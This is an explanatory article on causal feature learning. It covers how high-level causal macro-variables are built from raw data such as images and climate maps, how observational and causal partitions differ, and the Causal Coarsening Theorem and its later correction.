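# Causal feature learning: finding high-level causes in raw data and using them to explain classifiers

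## What problem does causal feature learning address?

Causal feature learning (CFL) is a framework for constructing high-level causes and effects from raw measurements. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona began developing it at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2014, drawing on machine learning and the theory of causal inference. CFL takes data in which no single number means much, such as the pixels of an image or the readings on a temperature map, and reduces it to a few variables with a handful of values each. Every value stands for a group of raw states that have the same effect on what the researcher wants to explain.

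Causal graphical models, which draw arrows from causes to effects, begin with a table whose columns already have a meaning, such as smoking, age and lung cancer. So does the potential-outcomes approach, which compares what would happen to the same person with and without a treatment. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) point out in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* that both approaches presuppose that someone has picked the columns. This is easy for smoking but much harder for the Pacific wind records used in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016), where each weekly map is a grid of 9 by 55 numbers. The wind speed at one of those 495 points is unlikely to be a cause worth naming. "Strong westerly winds" might be one, but that is a pattern across many points, and the table has no column for it.

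Scientists usually fill this gap by hand. *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) describes a neuroscientist who notices that a neuron fires in response to some pictures of people. The neuroscientist tries different poses, hides parts of the body, and after many rounds concludes that the neuron responds to female faces. But the pictures in each round come from the scientist's own guesses. If the neuron actually responds to some arrangement of light and dark that nobody thought of, the experiments may never reveal it. CFL is meant to derive the guesses from the data instead, and then test them with few experiments.

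### Micro-variables and macro-variables

A micro-variable is a low-level measurement with a very large number of possible states, each of which could be, for example, a whole image or temperature map. A macro-variable is a function that maps many of the micro-variable's states to each of its own values. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. The full state of a gas consists of the mass and velocity of every particle, and an enormous number of these states have the same mean kinetic energy and therefore the same temperature.

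El Niño works the same way, though its rule looks more arbitrary. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration averages the sea surface temperature over three months in one stretch of the Pacific, between 120° and 170° west and within 5° of the equator, and counts it as an El Niño if the average is more than 0.5°C above normal. The rule reduces a map of hundreds of numbers to a yes or a no. Chalupka and colleagues argue that if El Niño is a real phenomenon, and not just a convention about thresholds, then a method given no information about El Niño should be able to find it in the relation between winds and sea temperatures.

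The low-level differences that a macro-variable should ignore depend on the effect being studied. Chalupka rejects the idea that the world has one true list of variables. People sort what they see into faces and objects, while an insect may find brightness, edges and motion more useful. Likewise, grouping Pacific wind maps by their effect on sea temperature may produce different groups than grouping them by their effect on average income in the United States.

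Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) argue in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* that the pixels of a picture constitute the face in it rather than cause it, in the way that atoms constitute a table. Two things can be cause and effect only if they can be changed independently, at least to some extent, and nobody can change the face in an image while leaving every pixel alone. For a similar reason, a quantity x is not a cause of 2x. In CFL, then, the causal arrow runs from the image to something outside it, such as a viewer's behaviour, and the image is linked to its own features by definition.

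That link is also asymmetric. Setting every pixel determines the face, but specifying only that the image contains a face leaves most of the pixels open. This asymmetry matters a good deal for experiments.

### Observing and intervening

A barometer predicts rain very well, but moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. In causal graphical models, P(T | X) is the probability of T among cases where X happens to have a certain value, while P(T | do(X)) is the probability of T after someone sets X to that value from outside. If X is the needle's position and T is rain, P(T | X) changes with X but P(T | do(X)) does not.

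The reason is atmospheric pressure, which drives both the needle and the rain. An unobserved common cause of this kind is a confounder. Write H for the pressure and h for its possible values, and the two probabilities come apart in a single term:

P(T | X = x) = Σₕ P(T | x, h) · P(h | x)

P(T | do(X = x)) = Σₕ P(T | x, h) · P(h)

The first sum gives extra weight to low-pressure days because a low needle is evidence of low pressure. In the second sum, someone has set the needle by hand, so its position is not evidence about the pressure, which keeps its ordinary distribution P(h). Once the pressure is fixed, the needle's position doesn't change the probability of rain, so P(T | x, h) equals P(T | h). The second sum therefore equals P(T), the overall probability of rain, wherever the needle is set.

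An image of the needle can still cause some things, even if it only predicts others. Chalupka and colleagues remark that seeing a particular reading may well cause someone to pack an umbrella.

In raw data, a feature that causes the effect and a feature that only predicts it can also be part of the same measurement. Chalupka illustrates this with an invented study of colour and skin conductance. The researchers record the main hue of a person's surroundings as an angle on the colour wheel, with pure red at 0°. Red hues, defined as those within 90° of pure red, raise skin conductance. Living in a warm climate also raises it, and people in warm climates are more likely to be surrounded by "warm" hues, which the example places between 0° and 180°. "Red" and "warm" are therefore both functions of the same angle, and both help to predict skin conductance. But repainting a room would change skin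 conductance only if the new colour moved the hue into or out of the red range. Changing from a cool shade to a warm one, neither of them red, would have no effect, because paint does not change the climate. A predictor trained on these records would tend to use both features, but an experimenter needs to know which one is the cause.

### Ambiguous manipulation

Even if there were no confounding and a researcher could set any variable at will, a high-level variable could still fail as a cause. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) shows how with a simplified example about cholesterol. In the example, blood carries cholesterol in two forms, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Researchers don't know about the two forms and measure only total cholesterol.

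| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium has no single effect on their risk of heart disease, because the effect depends on how the treatment changes HDL and LDL. If it raises HDL and lowers LDL, the risk is 10%, and if it does the reverse, the risk is 80%. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous because the value of the high-level variable, total cholesterol, does not determine the values of the underlying causes, HDL and LDL.

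Observational data do not reveal this. In the example, a fifth of people have high HDL and two fifths have high LDL, independently of each other. The overall rate of heart disease is then about 48%, and the rate among people with medium total cholesterol is about 61%. The 61% figure is correct as a prediction, but it does not describe the result of either possible treatment. It is a weighted average of the two results, and it is closer to 80% only because a medium total comes from high LDL more often than from high HDL in this population.

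A randomised trial doesn't avoid this problem. Trials of two different drugs might give very different numbers, and neither trial's results would show that the effect depended on how the drug worked. Reporting a single number as the effect is therefore misleading. Spirtes and Scheines think a researcher without further information can instead report the whole range of possible effects, put prior probabilities on the underlying variables, or answer "can't tell".

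They then change the figures so that the risk is 10% at low total cholesterol, 30% at medium and 80% at high, with both routes to a medium total giving the same 30%. The total can now be treated as a cause of heart disease, and a doctor can ignore the split when treating that disease. But the example also includes a second illness that depends on HDL alone. How the doctor reaches the target still matters for that illness, so whether a variable is too coarse depends on the effect.

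CFL turns this lesson into a two-part rule for constructing macro-variables, which Eberhardt states in *Causal Macro Variables*. It merges low-level states that have the same causal effect, but not if merging them would make a manipulation ambiguous. Every value of a causal macro-variable must therefore have one well-defined effect, however a researcher brings that value about. The effect can be probabilistic, such as a 30% risk, as long as the probability is the same for every low-level state in the group.

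This demand is strict, and not everyone who works on the problem accepts it. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) use the same cholesterol example to discuss a closely related demand, the "abstract invariance condition". They object that researchers can rarely check the condition and that any method which compresses data is likely to violate it. They instead keep the ambiguous variable and treat an intervention on it as a probability distribution over the low-level interventions it might stand for. This gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the distribution, and a doctor choosing between two cholesterol drugs would still want to know which of the two risks applies. The stricter demand seems right for that purpose. Xia and Bareinboim also note that CFL's version is weaker than the full condition, since it compares only the probabilities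 of outcomes and not the whole mechanism behind them, and that this lets researchers check it against data.

### Where the framework came from

The idea of grouping states by what follows from them predates CFL and comes from computational mechanics, a theory of pattern and prediction in physics. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) group two histories of a process together whenever both lead to the same probability distribution over futures. They prove that these groups predict the future as well as the entire past does, and that no equally predictive grouping is simpler.

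They call these groups "causal states", although by their own account causality enters the theory "only in an extremely weak sense", which is that one kind of event regularly follows another. By that standard, a falling barometer needle would count as a cause of rain. Chalupka therefore treats the grouping as equivalent to the first step of CFL, which is purely observational and groups states that predict the same thing. The second step regroups the states by what happens when someone sets them, using the do-notation and the treatment of confounders from causal graphical models.

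The three researchers first looked for what in an image causes a behaviour they had specified in advance, in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* they constructed the effect from raw data as well. The El Niño study followed in 2016, and Chalupka's thesis and an overview article, *Causal Feature Learning* (2017), brought the work together.

### Feature selection and causal representation learning

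Feature selection is a similar but much easier task. A researcher supplies a list of candidate features, and an algorithm keeps the best of them, in some versions by a causal criterion. If the right feature is not on the list, the algorithm cannot find it. CFL starts without a list, so every function of the raw data is a candidate. Even a black-and-white image of three pixels by three has 512 possible states, and the number of yes-or-no features that could be defined on them has 155 digits, far too many for an algorithm to try one by one. CFL instead groups images by their effects and uses the groups to define the feature.

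The difference from causal representation learning is less obvious, since researchers in that field also want high-level causal variables from images, text or time series. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes the goal as recovering hidden variables, and the causal relations among them, from low-level observations that mix them together. The central concern is identifiability, which means whether the observed data are enough to determine the hidden variables that generated them, apart from differences that no data could settle.

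CFL's macro-variables are functions of the image, and they are causal because the image influences something else. Hidden factors appear in the framework mainly as confounders, and CFL users don't have to reconstruct them. Suppose a set of photographs differ only in where the photographer put the lamp, and the lamp's position doesn't affect whether a viewer recognises the face. Successful causal representation learning would recover the lamp's position, because it helped to produce the pixels. With recognition as the effect, CFL would put all of these photographs into one group.

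## When is a feature of raw data a cause?

To group photographs by their effect, we need a definition of "effect" that still works when something unobserved influences both the photograph and the outcome. Chalupka and colleagues first define it for the simplest case, where the cause is an image and the effect is a behaviour T that either occurs (T = 1) or does not (T = 0). For example, T might be whether a particular neuron fires well above its usual rate within half a second after the image appears.

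### A model of images and behaviour

In their model, a set of hidden variables H describes the state of the world that produced the image. H influences the image I, and the image influences T. Some parts of H may also influence T by a route that bypasses the image, and these are the confounders. The probability of a given image occurring together with a given behaviour is then

P(T, I) = Σₕ P(T | I, h) · P(I | h) · P(h)

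Read from right to left, the model describes a world in some state h, which produces an image. The image and the state together fix the probability of the behaviour T. All the variables are discrete, though the number of possible images can be enormous. The model assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and that the image does not depict it. Otherwise the behaviour could cause the image, as it would in a photograph of the viewer's own reaction.

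The standard example is a made-up world of black-and-white images. Two fair coin flips, H1 and H2, determine which kinds of bars each image contains. If H1 = 1, the image has at least one vertical bar (a complete column of black pixels), and if H1 = 0, it has none. H2 does the same for horizontal bars (complete rows of black pixels). The rest of the image is random.

H1 also influences T directly, while H2 influences it only through the image. Chalupka suggests thinking of H1 as the presence of a tree nearby. One can imagine a tree adding vertical lines to the view and also affecting the neuron in some other way, for instance through the sound of its leaves. The probability that the behaviour does not occur, P(T = 0), depends only on H1 and on whether the image has a horizontal bar:

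| | H1 = 0 | H1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No horizontal bar | 1 | .66 |
| Horizontal bar | .33 | 0 |

### The observational partition

Someone who only watches this world sees the images and the behaviour but not the coins. The observational partition puts two images i and j in the same cell if they give the same probabilities for the behaviour, that is, if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j). As with the barometer, each of these probabilities is an average over the hidden states consistent with the observation. Here the average is trivial, because an image has a vertical bar exactly when H1 = 1 and so reveals that coin. The probability of T = 0 is 1 for an image with no bars (H1 = 0), .66 for one with only a vertical bar (H1 = 1), .33 for one with only a horizontal bar (H1 = 0), and 0 for one with both (H1 = 1).

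The observational partition therefore has four cells, however many images there are. For example, the 512 possible three-by-three-pixel images divide into 265 with no bars, 78 with only vertical bars, 78 with only horizontal bars and 91 with both. An ideal classifier trained to predict T from these images would only need to tell these four groups apart.

### Manipulation and the causal partition

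A manipulation, man(I = i), changes the pixels to those of image i and leaves everything else as it was, including H. Drawing a vertical line on a picture does not plant a tree. As with a needle set by hand, each hidden state keeps its ordinary probability:

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) · P(h)

Since H1 is a fair coin, both of its states get a weight of one half. For any image without a horizontal bar, the calculation is

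P(T = 0 | man(i)) = (1 × .5) + (.66 × .5) = .83

and for any image with one it is

P(T = 0 | man(i)) = (.33 × .5) + (0 × .5) = .165, or about .17

Vertical bars do not enter into either calculation. The causal partition puts two images in the same cell if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)), and so it merges the four observational cells into two:

| Image | P(T = 0) when observed | P(T = 0) after manipulation |
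|---|---|---|
| No bars | 1 | .83 |
| Vertical bar only | .66 | .83 |
| Horizontal bar only | .33 | .17 |
| Both bars | 0 | .17 |

A researcher who relied on the middle column would expect adding a vertical bar to an empty image to lower the probability from 1 to .66, but the probability is .83 with or without the bar. Half of the terms in these sums describe cases that never occur without intervention, such as an image with a vertical bar when H1 = 0. The model still specifies what happens in those cases.

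In the numbers Chalupka and colleagues give, the vertical bar correlates with T less strongly than the horizontal bar does, though they remark that it correlates as strongly. Seeing a horizontal bar lowers the probability of T = 0 from .83 to about .17, while seeing a vertical bar lowers it half as much, from about .67 to .33. Their general point still holds, because with different numbers the non-causal feature could be the better predictor.

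### The visual cause and the spurious correlate

The visual cause C is the variable that has one value for each cell of the causal partition. In the bars example it has two values, one for images with a horizontal bar and one for images without. To predict the result of changing to any image, it is enough to know which cell the image is in and to have measured the effect of one image from that cell.

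C is the only variable that fits the definition, except that its values could have different names. Merging two of its cells would make a manipulation ambiguous, as with total cholesterol. Splitting a cell, for example by the position of the horizontal bar, would create two values with the same effect.

C leaves out whatever else in the image helps predict T. The spurious correlate S captures that information by numbering the observational cells inside each causal cell. In the example, each causal cell contains two observational cells, one with vertical bars and one without, so S can indicate whether a vertical bar is present.

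S doesn't have to indicate the vertical bar, though, because the numbering within each causal cell is arbitrary. Suppose that among images without a horizontal bar, S = 1 for those with no bars and S = 2 for those with a vertical bar, but that among images with a horizontal bar, S = 2 for those without a vertical bar and S = 1 for those with one. S = 1 then means "no bars or both kinds" and S = 2 means "exactly one kind", which satisfies the definition just as well. The definition determines which distinctions S must make within each causal cell, but someone still has to find a numbering that gives S a readable meaning across the cells.

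Chalupka and colleagues reserve the do-notation for macro-variables such as C and S, and use man for changes to the pixels themselves. In their first paper, do(C = c) means changing the image so that C = c and S stays the same. In the example, this would mean adding a horizontal bar without adding or removing a vertical one. Changing one variable without the other may be difficult because C and S can involve the same pixels, whereas smoking and lung cancer are in different places. For example, C might be the average brightness of an image and S the presence of some shape in it.

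Changing C while holding S fixed may be impossible. If one causal cell contains three observational cells and another contains only one, an image with S = 3 in the first has no counterpart in the second. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* drops the requirement to hold S fixed and uses do(C = c) to mean a change to any image with C = c. The predictions about T stay the same because all images in a causal cell have the same effect on T.

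### What C and S preserve

The Complete Macro-variable Description theorem states that C and S together keep everything in the image that bears on T, and do so as economically as possible. It has two parts:

1. P(T | I) = P(T | C, S).
2. Any other variable X that predicts T as well as the image does, so that P(T | X) = P(T | I), has entropy H(X) ≥ H(C, S).

Here H( ) means Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a variable's value, not the hidden variables. In the bars example, the four combinations of C and S are equally likely, so recording which one occurred takes two bits. Recording a whole three-by-three image from this example takes about 8.8 bits on average, and the other 6.8 bits don't help predict T.

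The first part follows from how S is constructed, because C and S together identify the observational cell. The proof of the second part assumes that the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one, which the Causal Coarsening Theorem shows is normally true. Each pair of values of C and S then corresponds to exactly one value of P(T | I). If X predicts T as well as the image does, X determines P(T | I), which in turn determines C and S. So C and S are a function of X, and a function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable.

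This theorem is about prediction. The pair (C, S) is the same as the observational partition, and the result resembles the one that Shalizi and Crutchfield had proved for the histories of a process. CFL adds the division of the pair into a part that changes T and a part that does not, which observation alone does not provide. The documentation for the group's software, CFL's *Background*, therefore gives the four observational groups as the target for the bars data and leaves the question of which differences between them are causal to later experiments.

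### Predictive information that stays in the cause

Chalupka and colleagues point out that S does not always capture all the confounding, because C can carry some of it too. In their example, an image is either all black or all white, and a hidden variable influences both the image and T. The two images have different effects on T, and they also predict different probabilities of T. Both partitions therefore have the same two cells, which leaves S nothing to distinguish, so it is constant. Yet P(T | C) still differs from P(T | do(C)), because the colour of the image is also evidence about the hidden variable.

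The bars example avoids this problem only because its two coins are independent. Suppose they land the same way nine times out of ten. Then nine in ten images without a horizontal bar come from H1 = 0, so the observed probability of T = 0 among them is (.9 × 1) + (.1 × .66), or about .97. Among images with a horizontal bar, it is (.9 × 0) + (.1 × .33), or about .03. The probabilities after manipulation are still .83 and .17, because each coin is fair on its own. Anyone who took C from the causal partition but used observed frequencies to estimate the effect of a horizontal bar would get about 93 percentage points, when the true effect is about 67.

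Chalupka adds that every distinction in C nevertheless makes a causal difference. C therefore correctly identifies which features matter, but measuring how much they matter requires experiments or some other way of removing the confounding.

### When the effect is raw data too

In many studies the effect is as unprocessed as the cause. A neuroscientist who records from a hundred neurons may not know in advance which patterns of firing to look for, and so has no T to start from. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka and colleagues replace T with a second micro-variable J, such as the whole recording, and define a partition on each side:

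- Two images i₁ and i₂ belong together if P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every possible recording j.
- Two recordings j₁ and j₂ belong together if P(j₁ | man(i)) = P(j₂ | man(i)) for every possible image i.

The fundamental cause C has one value for each group of images, and the fundamental effect E has one value for each group of recordings.

Their illustration is a computer simulation of 100 neurons. If the image contains a horizontal bar, half of the neurons produce a joint pulse of activity with probability .8. If it contains a vertical bar, the same half falls into a rhythm of 30 cycles per second (30 Hz), also with probability .8. The image does not affect the other half, which is rhythmic about half the time, as if the experimenter had put some electrodes in a part of the brain not involved in vision. The simulation has no confounding.

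C has four values, for images with neither bar, one of the two, or both. E also has four, for recordings with neither response, one of the two, or both. The two mechanisms work independently, so for an image with both bars the probability of getting both responses is .8 × .8 = .64. The whole causal relationship fits into a small table:

| Image | Neither response | Pulse only | Rhythm only | Both responses |
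|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bars | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal bar only | .2 | .8 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical bar only | .2 | 0 | .8 | 0 |
| Both bars | .04 | .16 | .16 | .64 |

The table omits the position of the bars, the random pixels and the exact timing of each spike. It also leaves out the rhythm in the other half of the neurons, though this may be one of the most striking patterns in the recordings.

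Chalupka and colleagues describe C and E as the coarsest partition that "losslessly recovers" the effects of manipulation. "Lossless" means that the table alone is enough to calculate P(j | man(i)) for any image i and any recording j. One takes the probability in the image's row and the recording's column, then divides it by the number of recordings in that column's group, since the definition makes those recordings equally likely. "Coarsest" means that merging any more groups would lose information about these effects. For example, if images with only a horizontal bar shared a row with images with only a vertical bar, that row would need two different probabilities for a pulse, .8 and 0.

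The Sufficient Causal Description theorem formalizes this result. It also establishes that E is the simplest partition of the recordings that is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps everything a set of recordings can reveal about the distribution they came from. A count of how often each value of E occurred would be a smaller summary, but it describes a whole set of recordings and does not correspond to a grouping of individual ones. The theorem has no matching result for C, because the idea of a sufficient statistic would apply only if the interventions had a probability distribution, which Chalupka and colleagues prefer not to assume.

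The rule for grouping recordings is stricter than the example suggests. If one recording is twice as likely as another whatever the image, the definition puts them in different groups because their probabilities differ, even though changing the image doesn't change their relative probability. In any realistic simulation, some noisy firing patterns are presumably more common than others, and the four-valued E ignores such differences. The simple table is better read as a description of what the images change than as a literal application of the definition to every possible recording.

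### Subsidiary causes

Someone who cares only about the pulse doesn't need all four rows. Eberhardt describes how to simplify the account without making it ambiguous. The researcher first coarsens the effect, here by reducing E to "pulse" or "no pulse", and then merges all the values of C that give the same probability of a pulse. That probability is .8 for images with only a horizontal bar and for images with both bars, and 0 for the others. The four kinds of image therefore become two, and the cause of the pulse is the presence of a horizontal bar.

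Chalupka and colleagues call such a pair a subsidiary cause and a subsidiary effect. Both must be strictly coarser than C and E, and the pair has to meet two conditions:

1. All the values of C merged into one value of the subsidiary cause have the same effect on the subsidiary effect.
2. Different values of the subsidiary cause have different effects.

The first condition rules out the vertical bar as a cause of the pulse. Among images with a vertical bar, the probability of a pulse is .8 if there is also a horizontal bar and 0 otherwise, so "add a vertical bar" is an ambiguous manipulation. The second condition rules out needlessly detailed answers, such as listing "horizontal bar with a vertical bar" and "horizontal bar without one" as separate causes of the pulse.

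These conditions also allow less obvious pairs of cause and effect. If the effect is whether the neurons respond at all, its probability is 0 with no bars, .8 with either kind of bar alone and .96 with both. Images with only one kind of bar therefore form a single class, whichever kind it is, and the subsidiary cause is the number of kinds of bar in the image. This number is a legitimate cause of "any response", even though it doesn't match either of the two mechanisms that the programmers built in.

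Chalupka and colleagues define non-interacting subsidiary variables to pick out those mechanisms. Two cause-effect pairs do not interact if the probability of both effects, after setting both causes, is always the product of the two separate probabilities. The pair of horizontal bar and pulse and the pair of vertical bar and rhythm meet this condition in every row of the table, and combining them gives back the full C and E. They take this as a strong sign that the pairs reflect independent physical mechanisms.

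Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence, a well-known rival account that combines causal ideas with information theory, also allows causal descriptions at several scales. *Causal Emergence* (2022) argues that the theory's macro-variables lead to significantly ambiguous interventions. A second objection is that leaving out a variable and then grouping states can give a different result from grouping the states first. CFL's rule for merging states avoids the ambiguity, but there may be no states that it allows us to merge.

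### Why exact macro-variables are special

A full description of how the three-by-three images affect T consists of 512 probabilities, one for each image. If these probabilities were drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance that any two would be exactly equal would be zero. Every image would then have its own effect, and C would be as detailed as the image. In this sense, almost all possible distributions have no causal macro-variable. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that the causes and effects they define may be only slightly coarser than the raw data, or no coarser at all. They also note that almost all systems have no subsidiary causes, because these require further equalities.

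Chalupka asks why anyone should expect such equalities. Two images can predict the same behaviour in two ways. They may have the same effect in every hidden state, with each hidden state also equally likely to produce either image. Or these numbers may differ between the two images in individual states but happen to balance out in the sum. Both cases are infinitely unlikely if the probabilities are drawn at random. But if the behaviour depends only on horizontal bars, all images with a horizontal bar have the same effect, which explains the first case. The second would be a coincidence. CFL therefore assumes that nature contains macro-variables, and treats only the second case as negligible.

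This seems a reasonable assumption for a neuron that detects edges or a gas with a temperature, but no one can prove mathematically that it holds for a given set of data. Eberhardt considers this a strength of the framework, because it makes the existence of macro-variables an empirical question. He also claims that CFL identifies a "privileged level of aggregation". That level is privileged only relative to a choice of cause and effect, and in some systems it is the level of the raw data.

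Exact equality is a hard standard to meet in messier fields. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, note that the partition becomes trivial when every low-level state has a different effect, and they look for groupings that are only approximately right. They require the average effect over any sufficiently large part of a group to be close to the average over the whole group, which is looser than requiring every state's effect to be close to that average. They use a result from graph theory about dividing large networks into evenly connected parts to prove that such groupings exist.

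The looser requirement makes macro-variables somewhat less useful, because an intervention always produces a single state, and that state's effect can be far from its group's average. The proof also uses the observed probabilities P(y | x), so its groups are causal only if there is no confounding or the data come from experiments.

Continuous quantities raise a separate difficulty. Temperature, for example, partitions the states of a gas into uncountably many cells. Chalupka notes that the Causal Coarsening Theorem did not cover such partitions, and the original form of CFL assumes that a manageable number of discrete values is enough. Huang and colleagues handle continuous outcomes by dividing them into intervals and comparing the probability of landing in each one. This deliberately coarsens the effect, but states still merge only if their probabilities match exactly, so using intervals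 does not guarantee that any will merge.

The raw measurements also have to be detailed enough to distinguish scenes that have different effects. If a camera records two such scenes as the same image, no grouping of images can separate them. Chalupka and colleagues assume this does not happen and leave open what their method would find if it did.

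## How far can observation replace experiment?

The causal partition groups images by what happens when someone changes them, so the direct way to find it is by experiment. Even for black-and-white images of three pixels by three, this means testing each of 512 images often enough to estimate a probability. For photographs, it is infeasible. Records of which images occurred and what followed are usually much easier to collect, and the Causal Coarsening Theorem is CFL's justification for relying mostly on them.

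### The theorem and its use

Under certain assumptions, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational one. This means that for any two images i and j,

if P(T | i) = P(T | j), then P(T | man(i)) = P(T | man(j)).

Confounding can make two images with the same effect look different, as it does with the vertical bars. But if the theorem applies, it almost never makes two images with different effects look the same. Chalupka and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

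1. Group the images by what they predict, using observational data.
2. Pick one image from each group and measure its effect by experiment.
3. Merge the groups whose images had the same effect.

In the bars example, four experiments replace 512, because each group's result applies to every image in it. When the effect is also raw data, Chalupka and colleagues similarly merge groups of recordings that are equally likely after every manipulation.

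Chalupka tries the procedure on a simulation of the invented study of colour and skin conductance. The observational data divide the colour wheel into four ranges, and one hue from each range then goes into an experiment with 25 trials:

| Range of hues | High conductance when observed | Hue tested | High conductance in the experiment | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 90° | 1 | 36° | 22 of 25 | .83 |
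| 90° to 180° | .33 | 100° | 1 of 25 | .10 |
| 180° to 270° | 0 | 195° | 6 of 25 | .10 |
| 270° to 360° | .80 | 320° | 23 of 25 | .83 |

A hundred trials are enough to recover the distinction between red and other hues. The results still need some interpretation, because someone has to decide that the difference between 1 in 25 and 6 in 25 is due to chance.

The number of experiments depends on how many groups there are, so the procedure saves nothing if every image predicts something different.

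### How observation can hide a causal difference

The theorem has exceptions, and a small example shows how they arise. Suppose a hidden variable H is a fair coin that influences both which image appears and whether the behaviour T occurs. Two of the images have these probabilities:

| | P(T = 1) if H = 0 | P(T = 1) if H = 1 | P(H = 1) given the image | P(T = 1) when observed | P(T = 1) after manipulation |
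|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | .2 | .6 | .5 | .4 | .4 |
| Image 2 | .1 | .5 | .75 | .4 | .3 |

For image 2, the observed probability is (.25 × .1) + (.75 × .5) = .4, while the probability after manipulation is (.5 × .1) + (.5 × .5) = .3. Image 2 is less likely than image 1 to produce the behaviour, whichever value H takes. But it tends to appear when H = 1, which makes the behaviour more likely. The two differences cancel exactly, so the observed probability is the same for both images.

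The procedure would put both images in one group and test only one. If the researcher picked image 1, the procedure would assign image 2 an effect of .4, which is wrong by ten percentage points.

### Why exact cancellation is rare

The cancellation depends on the coin being fair. Let g be the probability that H = 1, and keep everything else about the two images as it was, so that image 1 is equally likely in both hidden states and image 2 is three times as likely when H = 1. Image 1 then predicts the behaviour with probability .2 + .4g, and image 2 with probability .1 + 1.2g/(1 + 2g). Setting these equal and rearranging gives

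8g² − 6g + 1 = 0

This equation has only two solutions, g = 1/4 and g = 1/2. For any other value of g, the two images predict different things and correctly end up in different groups.

The proof of the theorem generalises this argument. It fixes the effect of every image in every hidden state and the probability that each hidden state produces each image, and varies only the probabilities of the hidden states. Chalupka first proves that this leaves the causal partition unchanged in almost all cases. Any two images with different effects then predict the same thing exactly when the probabilities of the hidden states satisfy a polynomial equation like the one above.

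Such an equation could in principle hold everywhere, as 0 = 0 does, but a single case where it fails rules this out. The easiest case to check is one where a single hidden state has nearly all the probability. Almost no confounding remains, so the images predict roughly what they cause. If they have different effects in that state, their predictions also differ.

If a polynomial equation fails at some point, it fails almost everywhere, meaning that its solutions have Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. A curve drawn on a sheet of paper, for example, has zero area. Because there are only finitely many pairs of images, the exceptions for all pairs together also have measure zero. The last step of the proof is to integrate over everything that was held fixed.

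Chalupka and colleagues adapted this technique from a 1995 proof by Christopher Meek about faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal discovery. A distribution is faithful if variables are statistically independent only where the causal graph implies it. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it by another, and the two effects cancel exactly. The drug and blood pressure would then be independent even though one causes the other, which violates faithfulness. Meek showed that such cancellations have measure zero.

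Faithfulness does not guarantee causal coarsening. Chalupka and colleagues give three probability tables for a cause with three states, all of which they describe as faithful. In one, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. In another, the observational partition is a coarsening of the causal one, and in the third, neither is a coarsening of the other. The theorem concerns whether two particular states of one variable predict the same thing, and faithfulness does not settle this because it concerns independence between whole variables. A researcher who assumes faithfulness therefore needs a further reason to trust the grouping.

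### The correction

The original theorem, in Chalupka and colleagues' first paper, was wrong. They claimed that, for a fixed observational partition, almost all distributions with that partition have a causal partition that coarsens it. They repeated the claim in 2016 for both causes and effects. A researcher would want the theorem in this form because the observational partition is what the data reveal.

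The two images from the example show why it fails. Keep image 1 as it is, and keep P(H = 1) given image 2 at .75. Let a and b be the probabilities that image 2 produces the behaviour when H = 0 and when H = 1. To hold the observational partition fixed, image 2 must go on predicting .4, so .25a + .75b = .4. Many pairs of values meet this condition:

| a | b | P(T = 1) when observed | P(T = 1) after manipulation |
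|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .2 | .4 | .6 |
| .7 | .3 | .4 | .5 |
| .4 | .4 | .4 | .4 |
| .1 | .5 | .4 | .3 |

Only one point on this line, a = b = .4, gives image 2 the same effect as image 1. So once the observational partition is fixed and puts the two images together, almost every possibility on the line is an exception to the theorem.

The original proof fails at this point. It first shows, correctly, that equal predictions impose an extra equation on images with different effects. It then reuses the same argument for only those distributions in which the predictions are already equal. But the equation holds in all of those distributions, so it no longer rules any of them out. Making the effects equal too now requires an extra equation.

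An anonymous reviewer of the group's 2017 overview article pointed out an error in the theorem. Chalupka thanks Jiji Zhang for pointing it out too, and writes that without Zhang's review the main theorem of the thesis "would likely still be wrong".

The corrected version fixes two other partitions. One is the causal partition. The other is the confounding partition, which puts two images together if every hidden state is equally likely to produce either of them, that is, if P(i | h) = P(j | h) for every h. Among the distributions with a given causal partition and a given confounding partition, those whose causal partition is not a coarsening of the observational one have measure zero. (The theorem as printed in the thesis has P(T | I) in place of P(I | H). Taken literally, this would fix the observational partition again, but the definition and the proof both use P(I | H).)

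Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, restate the theorem without fixing any partition. This version is true but offers little help. In almost all possible distributions, no two images predict exactly the same thing, so the observational partition has one image per group. Any partition is a coarsening of that one, so the researcher still has to test every image. Chalupka makes the same point when explaining why the theorem has to deal with cases where the observational partition is already coarse.

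### Shared mechanisms or coincidence

After the correction, the theorem establishes that two images with different effects almost never predict the same thing. A researcher has the reverse problem of starting with two images that predict the same thing and asking whether they have the same effect. The theorem alone can't settle this, because the answer also depends on how common it is for two images to have different effects. Similarly, a patient who tests negative on a test that rarely misses a disease can't work out how likely they are to be healthy without knowing how common the disease is.

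Chalupka fills the gap by assuming, as described earlier, that images that predict the same thing do so because they share a mechanism. Images 1 and 2 are an exception, since their predictions match only because different numbers happen to balance out.

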